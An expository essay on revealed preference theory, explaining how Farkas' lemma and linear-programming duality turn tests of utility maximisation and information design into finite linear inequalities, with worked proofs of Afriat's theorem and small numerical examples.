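# Testing theories of choice with linear inequalities and duality: from Afriat's theorem to tests of information design

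## The question and the mathematics it needs

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics that works back from people's choices to what could have led to them. An analyst might have a record of what a household bought at last year's prices and at this year's, or of the verdicts a judge reached in different cases. The record doesn't include the household's tastes or what the judge knew when she ruled. The analyst asks whether any utility function (a numerical score for each option, higher for options the chooser likes better) would make every purchase the best the household could afford, or whether any source of information would make every verdict sensible. A utility function or source of information that makes every observed choice optimal *rationalises* the data.

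The record is finite, but there are infinitely many candidates for the hidden object, so nobody can try them one at a time. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 that, for household purchases, the search can be replaced by solving a finite system of linear inequalities. Economists have since found similar reductions for theories of random taste, costly attention and persuasion. All these reductions rely mainly on two closely related results, Farkas' lemma and the duality theorem of linear programming. Using them takes only school algebra.

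### Why "if and only if"

Most theories have some consequence that is easy to check. For example, a person with stable preferences who takes tea over coffee on Monday should not take coffee over tea on Tuesday. Suppose she takes tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. She never reversed a choice between two drinks, so she passes the check, but no ranking of the three drinks fits her choices unless she is indifferent among them, which every test has to rule out. A further check for cycles of three would still miss a cycle of four. Checking one consequence at a time is therefore informative only when a check fails.

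If a condition is both necessary and sufficient for a theory, every record that meets it is consistent with the theory. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, stress that Afriat's condition on purchases is the *only* consequence of utility maximisation, because any record that meets it can be explained by a well-behaved utility function. Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, generalise the idea. They define a theory's empirical content as the theory weakened just enough that data could refute every claim that remains. Observation cannot distinguish two theories with the same empirical content, however different they look.

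The more familiar way to test a theory of demand is to pick a formula, fit it to the data and test restrictions on the coefficients. If the restrictions fail, the analyst can't tell whether the formula was wrong or the consumer wasn't maximising anything. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, tested for utility maximisation "without making any assumptions concerning the parametric form" of utility or demand, so a wrong formula can't explain a failed test.

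Passing the test shows only that some utility function fits the purchases, and very many may fit. *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) gives an extreme case. If, at each purchase, the consumer could not have afforded any of the other observed bundles, then for any ranking of the bundles the analyst can construct a utility function that has that ranking and explains all the purchases.

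Farkas' lemma shows how data can refute the claim "there is a utility function that explains these choices", which looks irrefutable because it only asserts that something exists. Chambers and colleagues recall Karl Popper's example: one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no finite number of sightings refutes "there is a non-white swan". *Revealed Preference and Systems of Polynomial Inequalities* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) presents the lemma as a way to remove the words "there is". The lemma makes an existence claim about something hidden equivalent to a "for all" claim, which in these tests ranges over rearrangements of the data.

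### Farkas' lemma

Take three inequalities in three unknown numbers:

u ≥ v + 1
v ≥ w
w ≥ u

Adding the left sides and the right sides gives u + v + w ≥ u + v + w + 1, which simplifies to 0 ≥ 1. This shows, without a search, that no three numbers satisfy all the rows. If the last row were w ≥ u − 2 instead, the sum would simplify to 0 ≥ −1, which is true, and u = 1, v = 0, w = 0 would be a solution.

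Obviously adding rows *can* expose a system with no solution. It is much less obvious that it always will, provided one may first multiply each row by a suitable nonnegative weight. That is the content of the lemma that carries the name of Gyula Farkas, a Hungarian mathematician and physicist who published his version in 1902. In symbols, write the system as Ax ≥ b, where x lists the unknowns, each row of the matrix A holds the coefficients of one inequality, and b lists the right-hand sides. Then exactly one of these is true:

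- some x satisfies Ax ≥ b;
- some p ≥ 0 satisfies pA = 0 and p·b > 0.

The vector p has one weight for each row. The condition pA = 0 means that the unknowns cancel when one adds the weighted rows. This leaves 0 ≥ p·b, which is false when p·b > 0. In the example, the rows u − v ≥ 1, v − w ≥ 0 and w − u ≥ 0 with weights p = (1, 1, 1) add up to 0 ≥ 1. Such a p is a *certificate* that the system has no solution. Anyone can check it by multiplying and adding, without trusting the person or computer that found it.

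A solution and a certificate cannot both exist. If x solved the system and p were a certificate, then 0 = (pA)x = p·(Ax) ≥ p·b > 0, a contradiction. It is harder to show that one of them must exist. Ball (2023), in *A Unified Theorem of the Alternative for Linear Inequalities*, proves this by eliminating the unknowns one at a time. Each row bounds the chosen unknown from below, bounds it from above, or does not contain it. A value for the unknown exists exactly when no lower bound exceeds any upper bound, so we can replace the rows that contain it with all those comparisons. Each new row is a sum of old rows with nonnegative weights. Once every unknown is gone, only comparisons between numbers remain. If they are all true, we can work backwards to find a solution. If one is false, the weights that produce it from the original rows form a certificate.

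In the three-line example, row 1 gives u ≥ v + 1 and row 3 gives u ≤ w, so eliminating u leaves w ≥ v + 1. Together with v ≥ w this puts v between w and w − 1. Eliminating v leaves 0 ≥ 1, and each original row has gone in once. (The procedure can produce a huge number of rows, so for large systems computers use faster algorithms.)

Border's (2020) lecture notes, *Inequalities and alternatives*, include a version of the result in which the coefficients are fractions or whole numbers, and the weights can then be whole numbers too. A weight of 3 means that a row appears three times in the sum. Since each row in these tests usually comes from an observed choice, a certificate is then a list of observed choices, possibly with repeats, that cannot all be optimal together.

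### Linear-programming duality

A linear programme minimises or maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Consider the problem of minimising c·x subject to Ax ≥ b. Its *dual* is the problem of maximising p·b subject to pA = c and p ≥ 0, where p gives a weight to each row of A. Any x and p that meet these constraints satisfy c·x = pAx ≥ p·b, so p·b is a lower bound on the minimum. By the duality theorem, if either problem has a finite optimum, so does the other, and the two optimal values are equal.

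In the solvable system, where the last row is w ≥ u − 2, the smallest possible value of u − w is 1. The weights (1, 1, 0) prove that it cannot be smaller, because adding the first two rows gives u − w ≥ 1. The solution u = 1, v = w = 0 attains this bound.

Farkas' lemma is the special case of duality with c = 0. The objective is then 0 for every x, so the only question is whether a permitted x exists. The dual always permits p = 0, which has value 0. If some permitted p has a positive value, scaling it up increases that value without limit, so the dual has no finite maximum and no x exists. If no permitted p has a positive value, the dual maximum is 0 and the duality theorem guarantees an x. Fostel and colleagues use this zero objective to prove Afriat's theorem, calling it "a standard trick" for verifying that a system of inequalities is consistent. Ball points out that duality and the lemma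 can each be derived directly from the other, and finds the lemma more convenient for most economic purposes. Duality is useful when the analyst wants a number as well as a yes or no.

### From choices to rows

This invented example has all the ingredients of the later tests. Each day, a courier can take a hilly route or a flat one. The analyst knows what each route paid each day, but not how much the courier's effort costs in money terms. We call this cost h for the hilly route and f for the flat one, and assume that both are the same every day.

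| | Hilly pays | Flat pays | She took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 8 | Hilly |
| Tuesday | 9 | 4 | Flat |

If Monday's choice was optimal, then 10 − h ≥ 8 − f, or f − h ≥ −2. If Tuesday's was optimal, then 4 − f ≥ 9 − h, or h − f ≥ 5. Adding the two inequalities cancels the unknown effort costs f and h and leaves 0 ≥ 3, which is false. So no effort costs can explain both choices.

The certificate is (1, 1), which corresponds to the courier swapping her choices and riding the flat route on Monday and the hilly one on Tuesday. She still rides each route once, so her total effort is the same whatever h and f are, but her pay rises from 10 + 4 = 14 to 8 + 9 = 17. If the hilly route had paid only 5 on Tuesday, the swap would have lowered her pay to 13, and any h that exceeds f by between 1 and 2 would explain her choices on both days.

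A swap like this is a *perturbation* of the data, a reallocation of observed choices that cannot bring a gain if the theory is true. In the certificate condition, pA = 0 means that the reallocation leaves the hidden part of the payoff unchanged, and p·b > 0 means that it raises the visible part.

The general method is the same. The analyst writes "each observed choice was at least as good as each alternative" as inequalities that are linear in the unknown object, which may be a utility, a cost or someone else's payoff. The analyst then takes the dual and works out how its weights, interpreted as a reallocation, change the data. If some reallocation brings a gain, the data are inconsistent with the theory. If none does, Farkas' lemma guarantees that an object satisfying the inequalities exists, and a computer can find it. Interpreting the weights takes the most ingenuity, because one has to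 recognize that a list of numbers describes, for instance, a cycle of purchases.

The lemma may not apply directly for two reasons. First, there are often infinitely many alternatives, since a household could have bought any bundle within its budget and a persuader could have arranged information in any way. The lemma then applies only after a proof that a finite list of alternatives is enough. Second, the unknowns may not enter linearly. Chambers and Echenique also treat systems in which unknowns multiply each other, which are harder to work with.

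### The agent who does not care

A consumer who is indifferent between everything is happy with any purchase. As Dziewulski and colleagues point out, a constant utility function therefore rationalises every possible dataset, so utility maximisation has no testable implications without further assumptions. The same problem appears in the three-line example if we drop the "+ 1", because u = v = w = 0 then solves it. Setting every utility to zero solves any system made up entirely of "at least as good as" inequalities.

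Every test needs an assumption that forces at least one inequality to be strict. For household purchases, the usual assumption is *local non-satiation*, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the consumer strictly prefers. If she bought one bundle when a second was strictly cheaper, she could also have afforded a bundle close to the second that she strictly preferred to it. Since she chose the first bundle instead, she must strictly prefer it to the second, which gives the analyst a strict inequality.

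The same problem arises whenever the unobserved object is a preference. Mensch (2025), in *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion*, tests whether an unseen party has been giving a decision maker information to steer her choices. If that party may be indifferent among all her actions, any way of informing her is optimal for him and there is nothing to test. Mensch therefore requires that he provide information only when he does strictly better than by providing none. The courier example is testable only because it assumes that a route takes the same effort every day. If the effort could change from day to day, any record of rides would fit the theory.

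Farkas' lemma above has ≥ in every row, while a strict preference is u > v. Ball handles this by scaling. If the other rows are comparisons such as v ≥ w, multiplying a whole solution by a large enough number makes the gap between u and v at least 1 and preserves the other inequalities, so u > v can be written as u ≥ v + 1. A certificate must then put positive weight on at least one strict row, so a cycle in which every link could be indifference is not a refutation.

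A failed test counts against the theory combined with the assumption that the agent is not indifferent, so someone who finds indifference plausible in a given setting can reasonably decline to treat the failure as evidence against the theory.

### States, beliefs and information

In several of the models the hidden object is what the chooser knew. The *state* is the unknown fact that matters for her payoff, the *prior* is her belief about it before she gets any information, and the *posterior* is her belief afterwards. An *information structure* is a rule giving the probability of each signal in each state. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, use a judge as their example. The defendant is guilty or innocent, and her prior that he is guilty is 0.3. An investigation reports "g" or "i" with these probabilities:

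| | If guilty | If innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Report g | 1 | 3/7 |
| Report i | 0 | 4/7 |

Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state after a signal is the probability of the state and the signal together, divided by the total probability of the signal. Report g arrives with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of that probability comes from guilty defendants, so the judge's posterior probability of guilt after g is 0.5. Report i arrives with probability 0.4 and only when the defendant is innocent, so her posterior probability of guilt after i is 0.

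The posteriors average to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior. A distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior is *Bayes-plausible*. Before she hears the evidence, a reasonable person can't expect it to move her belief in one direction on average. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only restriction, so some information structure produces any given Bayes-plausible distribution. A posterior μ arises with total probability τ if its signal is sent in each state with probability μ(state) × τ / prior(state). For example, suppose the judge's posterior is to be 0.9 a quarter of the time and 0.1 otherwise, which averages to 0.3. The signal for 0.9 must then be sent with probability 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75 if the defendant is guilty and 0.1 × 0.25 / 0.7 = 1/28 if he is innocent.

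Bayes-plausibility makes it possible to study information with linear inequalities. Once the analyst has fixed a finite list of possible posteriors, the unknowns are their probabilities, and Bayes-plausibility is a linear equation in them. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, the judge convicts only when she thinks guilt at least as likely as innocence, and she convicted everybody. If her posteriors were 0.5 and 0.8, with probabilities s and t, then s + t = 1 and 0.5s + 0.8t = 0.3. Subtracting half of the first equation from the second gives 0.3t = −0.2, which no probability satisfies. Other posteriors of 0.5 or more also fail, because their average cannot be 0.3. So with this prior, no information structure can account for her verdicts.

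## Afriat's theorem and its sufficiency proof, 1938 to 2004

A shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals something about her tastes. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on such comparisons. His condition, the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, concerns pairs of purchases. In the form economists now apply to data, a shopper violates it if she buys bundle x when y would have cost no more, and on another day buys y when x would have cost strictly less.

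Samuelson thought that this condition was enough to recover a utility function, as Fostel and colleagues recall. These invented purchases of bread, cheese and wine show why it isn't:

| Day | Prices | She bought | Cost of x1 | Cost of x2 | Cost of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 1 | x1 = (1, 2, 0) | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 1 | x2 = (0, 1, 2) | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | x3 = (2, 0, 1) | 3 | 5 | 4 |

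She spent 4 every day. On day 1 she could have afforded x2 but not x3, on day 2 x3 but not x1, and on day 3 x1 but not x2. No two of her choices contradict each other, so she satisfies the weak axiom. But each day she chose a bundle over a cheaper one: x1 over x2, x2 over x3, and x3 over x1. If she always prefers a little more of everything, no utility function can rank the bundles that way.

Hendrik Houthakker's *strong axiom* of 1950 excludes cycles of every length. The example needs three goods because, as Dziewulski and colleagues report, with only two, any record that passes the pairwise check is also free of longer cycles. Houthakker had in mind a demand function, which gives a single best bundle for each combination of prices and income, so his axiom also excludes ties. Suppose a shopper faces the same prices on two days and spends the same amount each day, buying four loaves and one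 cheese on the first and one loaf and four cheeses on the second. She violates the strong axiom, although she may like the two bundles equally.

Afriat's condition allows such ties and applies directly to a finite list of purchases. Afriat (1964) first circulated the theorem in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a discussion paper of the Cowles Foundation at Yale, and the *International Economic Review* published it in February 1967.

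### The theorem

Let p_i be the list of prices on day i and x_i the bundle that the shopper bought. The product p_i·x_j, which adds up price times quantity over all goods, is what bundle j would have cost on day i. The theorem uses only the numbers

a_ij = p_i·(x_j − x_i),

which measure how much more bundle j would have cost on day i than the bundle she bought. If a_ij is negative, bundle j was strictly cheaper, so a locally non-satiated shopper strictly prefers x_i to x_j. If a_ij is zero, she could just have afforded bundle j and therefore likes x_i at least as much. If a_ij is positive, she couldn't afford bundle j that day, and her choice is no direct evidence about the pair.

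A record satisfies the *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, if every cycle of days i, j, k, …, r, i with a_ij ≤ 0, a_jk ≤ 0, …, a_ri ≤ 0 has a_ij = a_jk = … = a_ri = 0. In other words, no such cycle may contain a strict preference. Varian introduced the name in 1982 for a condition that Afriat had called cyclical consistency.

The *Afriat inequalities* are a linear system with two unknown numbers for each day, φ_i and λ_i:

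φ_j ≤ φ_i + λ_i a_ij for all i and j, with every λ_i > 0.

Here φ_i is the utility of the bundle she bought on day i, and λ_i is the extra utility that one more unit of money would have given her that day. The inequalities come from *concave* utility functions, for which the utility of a mixture of two bundles is at least the same mixture of their utilities. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes. At the bundle she chose, the slopes of the tangent plane are proportional to the prices, because otherwise she could have gained by moving money from one good to another. So moving from x_i to x_j raises her utility by at most λ_i times the extra cost a_ij.

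Afriat's theorem, in the version that Fostel and colleagues state, is that these four conditions are equivalent:

- some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the data;
- the data satisfy GARP;
- the Afriat inequalities have a solution;
- some continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function, made of finitely many flat pieces, rationalises the data.

The last condition implies the first. The first implies GARP because utility cannot fall at every step around a cycle and end where it started. The Afriat inequalities also imply GARP directly. Adding them around a cycle cancels every φ and leaves λ_i a_ij + λ_j a_jk + … + λ_r a_ri ≥ 0, so if no term is positive, every term is zero. The remaining steps are to build a utility function from a solution of the inequalities, which takes a few lines, and to derive a solution from GARP, which is difficult. Most later proofs are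 attempts to simplify this derivation.

The link from utility maximization to GARP depends on the consumer being able to buy goods in small amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example in which goods come only in whole units. A consumer buys one unit of the first good at prices 3 and 2, and one unit of the second at prices 2 and 3. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 1 less, so her choices violate GARP. But if she wants as many items as possible, she could not have done better either time, because buying the cheaper good would have left her with only 1, too little for a second unit.

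### A record that passes and a record that fails

Suppose a shopper buys 4 loaves and 1 cheese at prices 2 and 1, and later 1 loaf and 3 cheeses when both cost 1. So p1 = (2, 1), x1 = (4, 1), p2 = (1, 1) and x2 = (1, 3). On day 1 she spent 9 and the other bundle would have cost 5, so a12 = −4. On day 2 she spent 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5, so a21 = 1. She preferred x1 when she could afford both and bought x2 when she could not, which is perfectly consistent. The Afriat inequalities are

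φ2 ≤ φ1 − 4λ1
φ1 ≤ φ2 + λ2

and φ = (0, −4), λ = (1, 4) solves them, with equality in both.

Adding the two inequalities gives λ2 ≥ 4λ1. So under any concave utility function that explains her choices, an extra unit of money was worth at least four times as much to her on day 2 as on day 1. That is not implausible, because she had less than half as much to spend on day 2.

Now suppose instead that on day 2 the prices were p2 = (1, 2) and she bought x2 = (1, 4). On day 1 she spent 9 and could have had x2 for 6. On day 2 she spent 9 and could have had x1 for 6. So a12 = a21 = −3, and the inequalities are

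φ2 ≤ φ1 − 3λ1
φ1 ≤ φ2 − 3λ2.

Their sum is 0 ≤ −3(λ1 + λ2), which is false for any positive λ1 and λ2. Each day she bought mostly the expensive good and paid 3 more than the other bundle would have cost. No concave utility function explains her choices, and by the theorem no locally non-satiated one does either.

### Building the utility function

Given a solution of the inequalities, Afriat defined

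u(x) = min over i of {φ_i + λ_i p_i·(x − x_i)}.

Each expression in braces is the tangent plane for one day. It rises with the quantity of every good, and so does their minimum u, which is also continuous and concave. At an observed bundle x_j, the expression for day j equals φ_j, and by the Afriat inequalities no other expression is smaller, so u(x_j) = φ_j. If she could have afforded a bundle x on day j, then p_j·(x − x_j) ≤ 0, so the expression for day j is at most φ_j at x. Since u(x) is no larger than that expression, u(x) ≤ φ_j = u(x_j), and therefore u rationalises the data.

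For the consistent record, with b loaves and c cheeses, the formula gives

u(b, c) = min{2b + c − 9, 4b + 4c − 20}.

At (4, 1) both expressions are 0, and at (1, 3) both are −4. She had 9 to spend on day 1, so 2b + c was at most 9 and she could not reach more than 0. She had 4 to spend on day 2, so b + c was at most 4 and she could not reach more than −4.

### Why finite demand data cannot refute concavity

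The theorem shows that if any locally non-satiated utility function can explain a consumer's observed purchases, a concave one can too. Concavity excludes many plausible tastes. For example, someone may enjoy an evening of wine or an evening of beer but dislike a mixture. At fixed prices, however, she will buy one or the other, and someone who liked the mixture just as much could have made the same purchases. *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’* (Polisson and Renou, 2016) takes its title from Samuelson's 1950 remark that such parts of a person's tastes "are shrouded in eternal darkness".

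The same ranking of bundles can be expressed by different utilities, but not all of them are consistent with a concave utility function that explains the consumer's choices. Suppose a consumer buys (4, 1) at prices 1 and 2, then (2, 2) at prices 2 and 2, then (2, 1) at prices 2 and 1, and ranks the three bundles in that order. If their utilities are 3, 1 and 0, a concave function must give (3, 1), the bundle halfway between the best and the worst, a utility of at least 1.5. At the second day's prices (3, 1) costs 8, the same as (2, 2), so she should have bought it instead. No concave function that explains her choices can therefore have these utilities. The utilities ¾, ½ and 0 express the same ranking but avoid this problem, because (3, 1) now needs a utility of only ⅜, which is less than the ½ assigned to (2, 2). Polisson and Renou complete this solution to Afriat's inequalities with λ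 = (⅛, ¼, ½).

For any finite record consistent with utility maximisation, the analyst can compress the gaps between the better bundles in this way until a concave function fits. This works only if the size of the gaps has no meaning of its own. When people choose among gambles and maximise expected utility, the relative size of the gaps affects their choices, so the analyst can't compress them at will. Polisson and Renou note that assuming concavity does restrict the data in that case. A consistent record may also have no concave explanation when budgets are curved.

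The record also has to be finite to guarantee a concave utility function. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Philip Reny that GARP is still necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility function to fit the record when there are infinitely many observations. But some infinite records fit only functions that are not concave. De Pascale and Pegon (2025), in *A Rockafellar theorem for cyclically quasi-monotone maps*, therefore look for functions that satisfy the weaker condition of *quasi-concavity*. This means that the bundles at least as good as any given one form a convex set, so a mixture of two of them is also at least as good.

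### Afriat's induction and the problem of ties

Afriat derived the inequalities from GARP by adding one observation at a time. His argument is correct if no a_ij with i ≠ j is zero, and Fostel and colleagues present this case in a few lines.

Under GARP, there is some day n on which she could not have bought any other observed bundle for less than she spent. Otherwise we could start from any day, move to one whose bundle was strictly cheaper at the current day's prices, and repeat. With finitely many days, we would eventually return to one we had visited, completing a cycle of strict preferences, which GARP rules out. Since none of the numbers is zero, every a_nj with j ≠ n is positive.

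Suppose we have already found φ and λ for the other n − 1 days. Day n adds two sets of inequalities. Those of the form φ_n ≤ φ_i + λ_i a_in hold if we choose φ_n low enough. Those of the form φ_j ≤ φ_n + λ_n a_nj then hold if we choose λ_n large enough, because every a_nj is positive.

If some a_nj is zero, raising λ_n does not help satisfy that inequality, which reduces to φ_j ≤ φ_n. φ_n must then be high enough for some inequalities and low enough for others. In the example of two bundles bought at the same prices for the same money, a12 = a21 = 0, so φ1 and φ2 must be equal. With more days, groups of bundles may tie. W. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Varian in 1982 gave correct proofs for the general case, but their inductions sometimes have to add several observations at once.

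Fostel and colleagues found a way to keep adding days one at a time. Before setting day n aside, they look for bundles j with a_nj = 0. The shopper revealed that she likes x_n at least as much as x_j, so any preference she revealed for x_i over x_n extends to x_j. They record this by replacing a_ij with the smaller of a_ij and a_in. The revised table for the n − 1 days still satisfies GARP, so by induction it has a solution. That solution satisfies φ_j ≤ φ_i + λ_i a_in for every i. Setting φ_n equal to the lowest of the bounds φ_i + λ_i a_in therefore makes it at least as high as φ_j, as required when a_nj = 0.

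Dziewulski and colleagues, building on a 2014 proof by John Quah, handle ties by first sorting the days into levels. A day's level is the length of the longest chain of strict preferences that ends at its bundle, so the best bundles come first, and all days on the same level receive the same φ. They then work down the levels, choosing φ low enough to satisfy every inequality from the levels above and then λ high enough to satisfy every inequality back up to them. GARP is needed only to show that a_ij ≥ 0 between days on the same level. If a_ij were negative, x_i would be strictly preferred to x_j, and x_j would be on a lower level. On the consistent record this gives φ1 = 0 and λ1 = 1, then φ2 = 0 + 1 × (−4) = −4, and then λ2 = (0 − (−4))/1 = 4.

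### The proof by duality

The inductions construct a solution. Fostel and colleagues' other proof instead shows that no certificate against a solution exists, using the zero objective described earlier. The linear programme is

minimise 0
subject to λ_i ≥ 1 for every i,
φ_i − φ_j + λ_i a_ij ≥ 0 for every i ≠ j.

Requiring λ_i ≥ 1 instead of λ_i > 0 costs nothing, by the scaling argument used earlier for strict preferences.

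In the dual, let y_i be the weight on λ_i ≥ 1 and z_ij the weight on the row for the pair i, j. The unknowns φ_i and λ_i each have to cancel, which gives the dual its two sets of constraints:

maximise y_1 + … + y_n
subject to Σ_j z_ij = Σ_j z_ji for every i,
y_i + Σ_j a_ij z_ij = 0 for every i,
y_i ≥ 0 and z_ij ≥ 0.

These weights describe a rearrangement of the shopper's purchases. Let z_ij be the number of times we give her bundle j on day i instead of the bundle she bought. The first constraint requires us to take bundle x_i away on day i exactly as often as we hand it out on other days. This makes the weights a *circulation*, a flow that leaves each point at the rate it arrives. The second constraint makes y_i the money we save on day i, and y_i ≥ 0 means that no day's total bill goes up. The dual problem is therefore to find the most we can save by rearranging her purchases without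 making her spend more on any day.

In the record that fails, swapping the two bundles saves 3 on each day, so the dual permits a rearrangement with a value of 6. In the record with bread, cheese and wine, moving each bundle back one day saves 1 on each of the three days. In the consistent record, swapping the bundles saves 4 on day 1 but adds 1 to the bill on day 2. The dual does not permit this, so the only permitted rearrangement is to leave the bundles where they are.

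The duality theorem implies that the Afriat inequalities have a solution if no permitted rearrangement saves money. Suppose the data satisfy GARP but some permitted rearrangement saves money.

1. Remove the idle parts. If the rearrangement contains a cycle on which every z is positive and every a is zero, reduce all the z's on that cycle by the smallest of them. The circulation still balances, and no y changes because the bundles on the cycle cost the same. At least one z becomes zero each time, so the process ends with no such cycle left.
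2. Find a saving. Some y_i is positive, so Σ_j a_ij z_ij is negative, and there must be a bundle j with z_ij > 0 and a_ij < 0.
3. Move on to day j. Since x_j goes to day i, something else must replace it on day j. The bill on day j can't rise, so at least one of the replacements, say bundle k, has a_jk ≤ 0. Go to day k and repeat.
4. Since there are finitely many days, some day must come up twice. The steps between its two appearances form a cycle on which every z is positive and no a is positive. By GARP every a on this cycle is zero. But step 1 removed all cycles of that kind, which is a contradiction.

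Step 1 is needed because a rearrangement that saves money may also move equally expensive bundles around in a loop. Without step 1, the walk in steps 2 to 4 could end up in that loop and prove nothing.

If the data fail the test, Farkas' lemma gives a circulation that saves money, and the walk extracts from it a single cycle of purchases that violates GARP. The analyst can therefore always report one cycle instead of a certificate with fractional weights.

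### The proof by negative cycles

Teo and Vohra (2003), in *Afriat's Theorem and Negative Cycles*, restate the problem using a graph with a point for each day and an arrow from day i to day j of length a_ij, which may be negative. Fostel and colleagues call a cycle *obviously negative* if none of its arrows has positive length and at least one has negative length. GARP holds exactly when there is no obviously negative cycle. Even then, a cycle can have negative total length, as in the consistent record, where the arrows have lengths −4 and 1.

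Now choose the λ's and give each arrow the length λ_i a_ij. With the λ's fixed, the Afriat inequalities become φ_j − φ_i ≤ λ_i a_ij, and they have a solution exactly when no cycle has negative total length. Adding them around a cycle shows that a negative one would be a contradiction. If there is none, let φ_j be the length of the shortest route from day 1 to day j. Going to day i and then taking the arrow to j is one such route, so φ_j ≤ φ_i + λ_i a_ij. (With a negative cycle there would be no shortest route, since one could go round it again and again.)

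So the difficult half of Afriat's theorem is that if a map has no obviously negative cycle, we can rescale the arrows leaving each point so that no cycle is negative. Teo and Vohra find the scales as follows.

They first ignore the positive arrows and give every negative arrow length −1 and every zero arrow length 0. Under GARP this simpler map has no negative cycle, so they can assign each day a number r that drops by at least 1 along every negative arrow and never rises along a zero arrow. Ranking the bundles by r is consistent with every preference the shopper revealed.

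Next they order the days from highest r to lowest. The first day gets λ = 1, and days with equal r get equal λ. Whenever r drops, they raise λ until the shortest positive arrow at the new scale is at least n − 1 times as long as the longest negative arrow at the old scale.

If all the days in a cycle have the same r, the cycle contains no negative arrow. Otherwise some arrow climbs from the cycle's lowest r to a higher one, and that arrow must be positive. No negative arrow leaves a day at the lowest r, because it would lead to a day with an even lower r. The cycle's negative arrows, at most n − 1 of them, therefore all leave days with higher r and so smaller λ's, and the climbing arrow is long enough to outweigh them combined.

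For the consistent record, the ranks are r = (0, −1). Starting from λ1 = 1, the rule requires λ2 × 1 ≥ 1 × 1 × 4, so λ2 = 4. The shortest route from day 1 to day 2 then has length −4, which again gives φ = (0, −4). The multipliers rise as the bundles get worse, which fits the idea that money matters more to someone who can buy less with it.

### Fixed multipliers and cyclical monotonicity

Suppose that money is worth the same to the shopper every day, so that every λ_i equals 1. The Afriat inequalities then have a solution exactly when

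a_ij + a_jk + … + a_ri ≥ 0

for every cycle of days. This is *cyclical monotonicity*: reassigning the bundles around any cycle of days does not lower the total bill. In general, it is the condition that reassigning choices around a cycle of situations never raises the total payoff, and here the payoff is the money left over.

Cyclical monotonicity is stricter than GARP, because a saving on one day can make up for a higher bill on another. The shopper in the consistent record spent 9 + 4 = 13. If she had swapped the two bundles, she would have spent 5 + 5 = 10, so she violates cyclical monotonicity even though she satisfies GARP. As Dziewulski and colleagues report, Donald Brown and Caterina Calsamiglia showed in 2007 that the condition characterises consumers whose utility is some function of the goods, plus the money they keep. Her purchases are therefore consistent with maximising utility,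 but not utility of that form.

Mathematicians already had a theorem about this condition. In 1966, R. Tyrrell Rockafellar proved that if a rule assigns one or more slopes to each point of a space, those slopes belong to a convex function exactly when the rule is cyclically monotone. De Pascale and Pegon start from his theorem. For demand data, the slopes are the prices with their signs reversed, since the negative of a concave utility function is convex. When every λ_i = 1, the shortest-route argument proves a finite version of Rockafellar's theorem. The rest of Afriat's theorem is about finding λ's for which Rockafellar's theorem applies.

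De Pascale and Pegon ask whether GARP has a similar counterpart for infinitely many points. They look for a quasi-concave utility function under a condition weaker than GARP, which rules out cycles in which every step is a strict preference. They find one whenever there is a single good. With more goods, they find one if the slopes are never zero and change from point to point at a locally bounded rate. They leave the general case open.

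Jean-Charles Rochet proved a version of the fixed-multiplier result in 1987 for sellers who don't know each customer's type. Suppose a seller can charge for each option and wants each type of customer to pick the option meant for them. A type-t customer will do so if v_t(f_t) − m_t ≥ v_t(f_s) − m_s for every other type s, where f_t is the option meant for type t, m_t is its charge, and v_t is the value that type t places on an option. When we add these inequalities around a cycle of types, the charges cancel, as the courier's effort costs did in the earlier example. Suitable charges exist exactly when no reassignment of the options around a cycle raises total value.

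The same comparison can be made with free multipliers. In a 2014 result that Dziewulski and colleagues describe, Rahul Deb and Debasis Mishra considered a seller who can also observe the customer's actual payoff and write a contract on it. Under a linear contract, a customer who reports type t receives a fixed amount u_t plus a share λ_t of the payoff. The conditions for honest reporting then have the structure of the Afriat inequalities, and a condition like GARP replaces cyclical monotonicity. Contracting on payoffs therefore lets the seller choose the shares λ_t, as the analyst chooses the multipliers λ in Afriat's inequalities.

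Another choice of payoff tests whether the shopper's utility doubles whenever she doubles the quantity of everything. Taking the logarithm of each bill and applying cyclical monotonicity gives the *homogeneous axiom of revealed preference*, which De Pascale and Pegon mention as a link to the mathematics of moving goods at least cost. In the consistent record, the 9 units of money she spent on day 1 would have bought 9/5 of bundle x2, so the utility of x2 can be at most 5/9 that of x1. Similarly, the utility of x1 can be at most 5/4 that of x2. Together these bounds imply that the utility of x2 is at most 25/36 of itself, which is impossible if utility is positive. Her record therefore passes Afriat's test but fails this one as well.

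### Separating planes, games and signs

The difficult step also has geometric proofs. Each cycle is assigned a list of n numbers, one per day. The entry for a day on the cycle is the length of the arrow by which the cycle leaves that day, and the entry for any other day is 0. GARP holds if every list with a negative entry also has a positive one. We need positive weights λ, one per day, that give every list a nonnegative weighted sum.

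The standard tool is the separating hyperplane theorem, which places a flat surface between two suitable convex sets that don't meet. To use it, we need to know that no *average* of the lists consists of zeros and negative numbers either. This can fail for arbitrary lists. For example, neither (−3, 1) nor (1, −3) is a violation, but their average is (−1, −1). He and Hu (2026) show in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* that it can't fail for lists that come from cycles. If an average has no positive entry, then wherever one of the cycles leaves a day by a positive arrow, another must leave the same day by a negative arrow to compensate. We follow one cycle until it is about to take a positive arrow, switch to one that leaves that day by a negative arrow, and continue in this way. Because there are finitely many days, the walk eventually closes into a cycle that violates GARP. The duality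 proof uses much the same walk.

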